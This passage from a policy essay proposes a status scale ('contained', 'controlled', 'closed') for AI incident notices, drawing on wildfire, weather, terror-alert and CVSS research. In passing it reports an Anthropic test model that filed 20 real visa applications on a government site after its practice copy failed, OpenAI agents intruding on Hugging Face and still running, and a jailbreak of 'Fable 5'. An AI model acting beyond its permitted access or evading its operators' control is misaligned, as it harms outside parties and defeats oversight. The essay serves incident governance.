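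The "controlled" status requires a test by someone outside the repair team, because people who make a fix tend to test only the routes they thought of. The tester can work for the same company if the notice says so, though someone from outside the company is better when the harm is severe. This requirement goes further than current law. According to GovAI, existing reporting rules don't reliably lead to an independent investigation. A five-person company may not be able to afford a tester, but it can truthfully leave the status at "contained".

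The watch period has to match how long new cases take to become known. In the records of 75 driverless car incidents that Abraham and colleagues studied, the average delay before a report was 170 days, and 57% of months had no incident. Someone following those incidents only through the press would learn almost nothing from a month with no reported incidents. A company that reads its own logs every day could use a much shorter watch period.

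A recent case shows how a fixed 30-day wait could be too short. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, some in May and some in August. If staff had noticed the first batch, made a fix that didn't work and waited 30 days, they could have closed the incident before the second batch.

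Gomez and colleagues suggest time windows for deciding whether two incidents belong to the same pattern. The window is about 30 days if the incidents share a technical cause, 60 if they share a way of using AI, and 90 if the same behaviour appears in different companies' models. These would make reasonable minimum watch periods, since a new case within the window ought to reopen the old incident, but they are too short where cases take longer to surface. A quiet period also proves little about an adversary who can wait, so the scale requires staff to cancel stolen passwords and remove hidden programs at "controlled", before they treat a lack of new cases as evidence.

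Some harm can't be undone, so a closing notice should list the harm that remains. Gomez and colleagues borrow an idea from the clean-up of polluted land, where regulators may accept some remaining contamination if it is compatible with the land's future use. A company could similarly close an incident in which its customers' details leaked, but the notice should tell those customers that their details are still exposed.

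Lowering an incident's status should be routine and require less evidence than raising it. A reasonable doubt is enough to lower the status the same day, as with the creek in the wildfire memo, but raising it takes a test or a search. Gomez and colleagues give an economic argument for a similar rule. When harm may be permanent and the facts are uncertain, keeping options open is valuable, so assessors should start from the worst case that the first reports allow. A company that keeps a feature off for a day too long loses a day's sales, but if it turns the feature on a day too early, it may not be able to undo the result.

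Some companies will avoid a label they might have to withdraw in public, and will stay at "partly contained" for longer than they need to. That is a problem, but a smaller one than a false "contained". Publishing every status change, up or down, in the same short format might make moving down less embarrassing.

### What must accompany the label

A status label needs five other pieces of information:

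- **Known scope** should follow Sidhu and colleagues' template, which marks figures as known, estimated or unknown.
- **Confidence** is how sure the organisation is of the label, with a reason. "Medium, because we could search only 60% of the logs" tells a reader much more than "medium".
- **Severity** goes in its own field. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* has a ready-made scale with five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for each of 13 kinds of harm. The tracker's own ratings come from an AI model reading reports of incidents, so a company with direct evidence should make its own.
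- **The time of the statement** matters because a label can be wrong by the evening.
- **The time of the next update** gives the label an expiry date. If that time passes without a new statement, readers should stop relying on the old one.

A percentage may appear only with its denominator, as in "85% of the 400 accounts we know about". On its own, "85% contained" could refer to accounts, messages, victims or tasks on a list.

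### A worked case: 400 stolen accounts

Suppose a company runs an AI model that can write and send email. Criminals use passwords leaked from an unrelated shopping site to take control of 400 customer accounts. Each account sends 50 fake invoices a day to small businesses. After eight days, a bank alerts the company, but nobody there knows how many accounts are affected.

| Day | Stolen accounts found | Status on the company's service | Reason |
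|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Not contained | The bank's examples lead to 12 accounts, and fake invoices are still going out |
| 2 | 340 | Partly contained | Staff lock all 340, but have searched only the chat app and not the accounts that connect through software |
| 4 | 340 | Contained | A search of the remaining accounts finds no more invoices with the same wording |
| 6 | 378 | Partly contained (reopened) | Staff trace an invoice sent on day 4 to an account that wasn't on the list |
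| 9 | 400 | Partly contained | Staff lock the last 22 accounts and start requiring a second login step from every customer |
| 11 | 400 | Contained | A full search by the new methods finds no others |
| 16 | 400 | Controlled | Another team can't get into any of 100 test accounts using leaked passwords |
| 44 | 400 | Closed | The watch period ends without a new case |

Staff made an honest mistake on day 4. They had searched for the wording of the fake invoices, but the criminals had used different wording on the other 60 accounts. On day 6 staff searched for the network addresses the criminals had logged in from and found 38 more accounts. They found the last 22 by checking every customer whose password was in the leak.

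From day 3 to day 6 the 60 accounts sent 3,000 fake invoices a day, or 12,000 in all. The last 22 accounts then sent another 3,300 by the end of day 9. The notice on day 4 should have given the company's confidence as "medium, because our search would miss reworded invoices". A fraud manager at the bank who read that would have had a reason to keep extra staff on, but might have sent them home after reading only "contained".

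On day 2 the company could truthfully have reported that it had locked 100% of the stolen accounts it had found. It had locked 85% of all the stolen accounts (340 of 400), but nobody could calculate that until day 9. On day 6 staff had found 38 more accounts but not yet locked them, so the locked share of found accounts fell to 90% (340 of 378), although no locked account had reopened. On day 2 the company should have written "340 of the 340 found so far, total unknown".

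The percentage contained also depends on what is counted. If the 60 missed accounts had been the busiest, sending 200 invoices a day each, locking 85% of the accounts would have stopped only 59% of the invoices (17,000 of 29,000 a day).

On day 6 the company might publish this:

> Reopened: partly contained on our service. Day 6, 16:00. Next update: day 7, 16:00.
>
> We have locked all 378 stolen accounts we have found so far, but we do not know the total. Our confidence is low because our earlier search missed 38 of them. We estimate the severity as substantial financial loss.
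>
> We cannot recall fake invoices that businesses have already received. Please phone your supplier before you pay an invoice from a new bank account.

The last paragraph covers what the company can't contain. By day 9 the criminals had sent about 215,000 invoices, and the leaked passwords might still work on other websites. The company can warn the banks and the account owners, but it can't stop a business from paying an invoice.

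The company sets the watch period using complaint delays from scams it has already closed. It shouldn't use delays from the current campaign, which would look too short because the slowest complaints haven't arrived yet. In the closed scams, 90% of complaints arrived within 18 days of the message and 99% within 35 days. The company therefore waits 35 days from the last known fake invoice, sent on day 9, until day 44.

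Suppose staff had missed one account, which kept sending 50 invoices a day, and one invoice in 500 leads to a complaint. The account would cause an average of 3.5 complaints over the 35-day watch. If the delays before complaints arrive follow an exponential distribution, about 2.75 would have arrived by the end. By the Poisson formula used for epidemics, the chance that none had arrived is exp(−2.75), or about 6%. After only 14 days the chance would be 47%, so two weeks without a complaint would be weak evidence that staff had found every account. The company's own log searches would lower both figures.

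Complaints will keep arriving throughout the watch, mostly about old invoices, so staff have to sort them by when the criminals sent the invoice. A complaint on day 30 about an invoice sent on day 1 doesn't reopen the incident, but one about an invoice sent on day 20 does.

### Three real incidents on the scale

The reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was contained twice, first by the model's withdrawal and then by the new classifier, though Anthropic's own block rate wouldn't be enough for "controlled". Withdrawal is awkward for the scale because no tester can get past a model that is switched off. A withdrawn model could easily qualify as "controlled", and the scale would then grade it above a working model with a very good classifier. Naming the barrier at least lets readers see why the withdrawn model has the higher grade.

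Grok's image editing was partly contained from 9 January, when X limited it to subscribers, and still was in early February. X could not contain images that people had already copied elsewhere. One label for the whole month is too coarse to show the sharp improvement on Grok's public account. To show this, X would have had to publish a figure for it, with its denominator, beside the label.

OpenAI's status for the Hugging Face intrusion on 5 July would have been "partly contained" at best, a poor basis for restarting the tests two days later.

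By 16 July Hugging Face could have reported "contained" for its own systems. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) says that Hugging Face had reported the attack to the local police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The police could therefore have received an accurate status of "contained" from Hugging Face while the agents were still running at OpenAI. Recording a separate status for each company doesn't help if nobody knows that the second company is involved.

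The scale also produces an awkward result for 29 July, when OpenAI found another version of the model still in use. Under the rules, OpenAI would have had to reopen the incident on its side, even though its network restrictions may have held throughout. It still seems better to reopen the incident and explain in the same notice that nothing appears to have escaped. If a company could instead correct the scope without changing the status, it could describe almost any bad discovery as a correction.

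## Whether a status scale would make reports clearer and easier to act on

The case for a status scale depends on four premises:

1. Readers misunderstand status words that a report doesn't define.
2. Readers act on a status, so a misunderstanding can do harm.
3. People who share definitions make fewer mistakes.
4. The people who write reports would apply the definitions honestly.

Researchers have studied versions of these premises for storms, volcanoes, terrorism, COVID-19 and software flaws. None of the studies described here tested status labels on AI incident reports, so they are only indirect evidence of how such labels would work.

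### What readers take the words to mean

Two wildfire experts believe that many people misunderstand "contained". In KSL's *Unified Fire Authority breaks down commonly used wildfire terms*, a Utah fire spokesman calls it probably the most misunderstood wildfire term and says some people see "0% contained" and wonder whether crews are doing anything. A fire ecologist in WUFT's *What does the 'percentage contained' really mean in a wildfire?* (2026) believes that people often misread "100% contained" too. These are impressions, and neither expert gives figures.

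The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification* (2018) covers seven American surveys, with 7,492 responses in total, that tested people's understanding of 21 weather alert terms. The share of correct answers ranged from 14.5% for "winter weather advisory" to 70.6% for "tornado warning". People in the winter surveys chose between three definitions, so random guessing would have scored about 33%. The 14.5% score suggests that many people were sure of a wrong meaning.

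But the Weather Service had already defined all these terms. A definition doesn't help people who never see it, so an AI incident notice would have to print the meaning beside the label.

People can also know a label without knowing what it requires of them. In October 2020 the British government sorted areas of England into three tiers of COVID-19 restrictions. *Tiered restrictions for COVID-19 in England* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2022) analysed a survey of 1,728 people taken two weeks later. Between 81% and 89% of respondents knew their tier. Of the 602 who had met friends or family from another household in the past week, only 51% knew the rules for doing so. That share may be low partly because people who knew the stricter rules had stayed at home.

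Simple bans seemed easier to remember than rules that depended on the setting. In the strictest tier, 76% knew that groups from different households couldn't meet indoors, but only 52% knew that up to six people could still meet in a park. "Contained" on an AI notice is more like the park rule, because customers can drop some precautions but not others.

### Labels that call for an action

Some evidence suggests that people act on a status. In the survey, 41% of people in the lowest tier had met another household that week, compared with 33% in the middle tier and 20% in the highest. However, the tiers carried legal restrictions, and the government had assigned them partly by local infection rates, so the label itself may have had little effect.

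*The Potential Economic Impact of Volcano Alerts* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) reports that an alert that stays above "normal" for a long time can lower local house prices. This study has the same problem, because buyers may be reacting to the alert, the volcano or both.

The US colour-coded terror alerts are a clearer case of a label that people knew but mostly didn't act on. The government introduced five levels in 2002, from green ("low") to red ("severe"), without explaining what a "high" or "severe" risk involved. *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) cites polling from 2003 in which 73% of people knew the current level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine in response. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but not during later ones.

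In 2009 a government task force split evenly on whether to keep the colour codes for terror alerts, according to its report, quoted by Security Debrief. All its members agreed that any colour system needed substantial reform. In January 2011 the government decided to scrap the colours (Thomas and Ryan, 2011, *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*).

In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Bruce Schneier compares the system's colours with DEFCON, the American military's five levels of readiness. Each change in DEFCON requires units to take specific actions. The colours required no specific action, so they only worried people. France also ties its alert levels to actions, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags.

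Shapiro and Cohen wanted the American government to agree in advance with states and companies on what each would do at each level. AI companies could make similar agreements in their contracts, with terms that depend on how each customer uses the model. A hospital that uses a health assistant might agree to turn off dosing advice at "not contained", restore it with a pharmacist checking each answer at "contained", and return to normal use at "controlled".

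A label is easiest to act on when all its readers face the same decision. In December 1989, a Boeing 747 lost power in all four engines during an eruption of Redoubt, a volcano in Alaska, and the crew restarted them only a kilometre above the nearby peaks. Fearnley and Beaven (2018), in *Volcano alert level systems*, describe how the scientist in charge then proposed a four-colour code for airlines. A meeting of about thirty specialists expanded it into a six-by-six matrix "so as to satisfy everyone". The observatory afterwards went back to four colours, and aviation authorities later adopted the code internationally.

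The illustrative AI scale is a six-by-six table. That may suit a response team, but a customer needs only the label, what it means and what to do.

Fearnley and Beaven also drew on interviews and observation at five American volcano observatories between 2007 and 2009. Alert levels made people aware that something was happening, but officials needed meetings and phone calls to understand it and decide what to do. This may be partly because American volcano alert levels describe activity without recommending a response. Even so, an AI company should give a phone number along with the status.

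### What shared definitions can't fix

Software security has had a shared scale for about two decades. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. A person answers eight questions about the flaw, such as whether an attack needs a user to do something, and a formula turns the answers into a score. CVSS comes with a specification, a user guide and 29 worked examples.

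People still apply CVSS inconsistently. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of flaw. The users disagreed on several of the questions. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of this group gave different severity ratings. Thirty percent of the users had never read the documentation.

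This is strong evidence that definitions don't guarantee agreement. It doesn't show whether they help, because Wunder and colleagues had no comparison group working without CVSS. People with only "mild" and "serious" to choose from might have disagreed more. Although 85% of the users considered CVSS inconsistent, 80% found it useful.

The disagreements had more to do with unclear questions than with users' experience or knowledge of the documents, so better wording would probably help more than training. On the AI scale, two engineers could check whether staff had blocked "every known route" by comparing lists, but they could argue at length about whether a barrier had withstood "foreseeable attempts". Before anyone adopts such a scale, people at several companies should separately grade the same dozen case files, and its drafters should rewrite any test they disagree on.

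### One score for every decision

CVSS is also an example of people using one number for too many decisions. Its publisher warns that it measures severity and shouldn't be used to measure risk. American federal agencies still based repair deadlines mainly on it for years, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives an instruction instead of a score. In the US government's version, the instruction is "Track", "Track*", "Attend" or "Act".

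*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied these three systems and a fourth to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. The systems agreed about as often as they would by chance, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. CVSS placed more than half of the flaws in its top three bands, which is little help to a team that can't fix everything, whereas EPSS placed four in its top three.

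Much of this disagreement is reasonable, because attackers may rarely exploit a severe flaw. Problems arise when an organisation uses one score alone to decide what to fix. Fewer than 20% of the flaws that attackers were later known to have exploited had ever had an EPSS score above 50% beforehand, so a company that fixed only flaws above 50% would have missed most of them. A score of 10% can still be a useful warning if most flaws score far lower.

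A score that suits one industry can also mislead another. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers hit in 2015. Equipment in power substations gets very low EPSS scores because criminals would struggle to make money from attacking it. Those scores can mislead a power company whose attackers want to cut off the electricity.

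Hellsten and colleagues therefore extended the forecast from 30 days to a year, assuming the monthly chance stays the same. If that chance is p, the chance over a year is 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30), so 1% becomes about 11.5%. The period also matters for "contained", because a barrier that staff expect to hold overnight is much weaker than one they expect to hold until the next software release.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) directed US federal agencies to start setting repair priorities by whether a system is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much they would gain by exploiting it. Agencies have until about 7 December to meet the new deadlines in every case, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. One security executive quoted there asks who will make sure that agencies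 assess their risks properly instead of treating the assessment as a formality.

An AI status could be misused in the same way if a regulator or customer treated "contained" as all they needed to know. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak poses a very different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's live systems on its own. Readers would also have to consider what they use the model for.

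### Reasons to declare containment early

The premise that reports will be honest is the weakest of the four. Wildfire commanders seem, if anything, slow to claim containment, but a company that claims it early can gain customers, better headlines and perhaps an end to its reporting duties.

Suppose a company has switched off a feature, at a cost of £200,000 a day. Staff need three more days to finish searching for other routes, which would cost £600,000. There is a 20% chance that they have missed one. If the company restores the feature now and a missed route exists, customers will lose £5 million and the company will lose £500,000 reopening the incident. Waiting would prevent both losses.

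Declaring containment now costs the company £100,000 on average (20% of £500,000), which is £500,000 less than waiting, but it also costs customers £1 million on average. The managers could choose this without being unusually dishonest, simply by believing the engineer whose view is more convenient.

A regulator might respond with a £3 million fine for any company that reopens an incident. The average cost of declaring early would rise to £700,000, so the company would wait. But suppose a company has already declared containment, and its staff then discover a missed route. Managers think there is a 50% chance that outsiders will find out if the company says nothing.

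| Rule | Average cost of reopening | Average cost of staying silent |
|---|---|---|
| £3 million fine for any reopening | £3.5 million | £1.75 million |
| £3 million fine only for false statements or concealment | £0.5 million | £1.75 million |

Switching from the broader fine to the narrower one means the company saves money by reporting the problem instead of hiding it. The narrower fine must also apply to a company that claims to have finished a search when it hasn't, even if it turns out to have missed nothing. The expected fine outweighs the £500,000 saved by declaring early only if the company thinks it has more than a one-in-six chance of being caught.

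Lawsuits can have the same effect as the broader fine. A company may fear that customers' lawyers will present a reopened incident as proof of carelessness, much as it may fear keeping a written record of a jailbreak report. Lawmakers could bar claimants from using the fact that a company quickly reopened an incident as evidence of negligence, but still let them use the logs, the test results and the original mistake. Companies would probably exploit this protection to some extent, so it should apply only if they reopen the incident within a set time of learning about the problem.

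Outside verification would reduce the need to guess at anyone's motives. According to Resilient Cyber, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing centre, independently verified Anthropic's figure of over 99% for blocking the jailbreak that Amazon reported. That helps support the status "contained" for that technique, but not "controlled". But an outside check can take days, and a tester who depends on the company for future work may not want to disappoint it.

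Resilient Cyber raises a related concern about AI companies running the severity scale that rates their own models. Its writer would prefer a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, to run the scale, and discloses being a founding member of OWASP's AI scoring project.

Companies may reopen incidents more readily if downgrades are ordinary. On 10 December 2017, officials lowered the containment figure for California's Thomas Fire from 15% to 10% because of the wind (KPCW, 2017). Hellsten and colleagues cite a study in which an average of 677 software flaws a day got a new EPSS score.

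Officials can also misuse a downgrade. In February 2003 the American government lowered its terror alert from orange to yellow, partly so that when the Iraq war began it could raise the level without reaching red. By August 2004, 38% of likely voters believed the alerts might be used for political reasons. An AI company should therefore have to state the evidence for every change in status, including changes that make it look cautious.

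### The case for free text

Someone could accept all these safeguards and still think a scale is premature, because AI incidents vary widely and serious ones are still rare enough for a regulator to read a full account of each. The person writing the account can say plainly that the agents are off but their stolen passwords still work, without anyone arguing over whether that counts as "partly contained".

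Volcano alert systems offer some support for this view. In 2006 the US Geological Survey replaced the local alert systems at its five observatories with a single standard. *Standardisation of the USGS Volcano Alert Level System (VALS)* (Fearnley, McGuire and colleagues) concluded that social, political and economic factors had driven the change more than scientific needs. One scale was hard to fit to volcanoes that behave differently and communities with different needs. The paper recommended a looser system that local users could adapt.

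AI incidents probably differ from one another more than volcanoes do. The illustrative scale already fits some of them awkwardly and leaves out standing conditions. If regulators made the scale compulsory now, companies could spend years forcing new kinds of incident into categories that don't suit them.

The National Weather Service has also decided to drop the term "advisory", which caused much of the confusion. Its examples of the replacement include "Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9AM to 8PM", which readers can understand without a glossary.

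However, the Weather Service's 2018 research also contains good evidence for distinct labels. Researchers randomly assigned people to see either the current alert terms or one of four alternatives in a series of messages about an imaginary storm or flood as it developed. After each message, people chose what they would do. One alternative used the word "warning" for all three upper levels and explained the severity only in the accompanying text. People who saw it gave significantly less protective responses than people who saw the current terms in 54 of 204 comparisons, and more protective responses in only 16, so many evidently relied on the headline.

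Free text also lets a company choose what to leave out. LastPass's notices and the invented notice about dosing advice are both free text. A regulator could prevent this with a form that requires companies to state what has stopped, what hasn't, how they know, what readers should do and when the next update is due. It could introduce the form immediately and add labels later. It would eventually want labels because nobody can quickly search several hundred paragraphs for the incidents that are still spreading.

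### An experiment with AI incident notices

Researchers could test these options by adapting the Weather Service's design. They would write full case files for several invented incidents, so that they knew exactly what had stopped and what hadn't. Each participant would then read one of four notices about the same incident:

- a short notice that says "contained" without defining it
- the same notice with a label from the scale, its definition and the recommended action
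- free text that answers the five questions, without a label
- the label and the free text together

Participants would decide whether to turn the product back on, whom to warn and which of two incidents should get their only engineer. A panel that had read the full case files would agree on the right answers beforehand. The panel is needed because a hospital can also do harm by keeping a useful system off for too long, so the study couldn't simply count a more protective response as a better one, as the Weather Service did.

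If 50% of people choose correctly after the undefined notice, researchers would need about 385 people per notice to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. The total would be about 1,540 members of the public, far fewer than the Weather Service surveyed. Hospital managers and regulators are harder to recruit. With about 90 of them per notice, the study could reliably detect only a larger improvement, from 50% to 70%.

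Some participants should also get an update that reopens the incident. Researchers could then measure whether people trust a company less after an honest downgrade than after an outsider exposes the same mistake. If trust falls equally in both cases, companies will have little commercial reason to be honest, and the case for legal protection will be stronger.

A separate experiment should test the people who write notices. Researchers would ask incident responders to grade the same case files, and would tell half of the responders that their company loses £200,000 for every day the product stays off. If that half chose "contained" more often, the researchers could test whether requiring responders to name the barrier and describe the search narrowed the gap. They should also ask all the responders to grade the files again nine months later, as Wunder and colleagues did.

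The researchers should publish in advance which results would count against the scale. If people who read only the free text decide as well as those who also see a label, the label doesn't help individual readers, though a regulator might still want it for sorting. If people who see a label are more likely to overlook remaining harm, companies should leave the label out of public notices.
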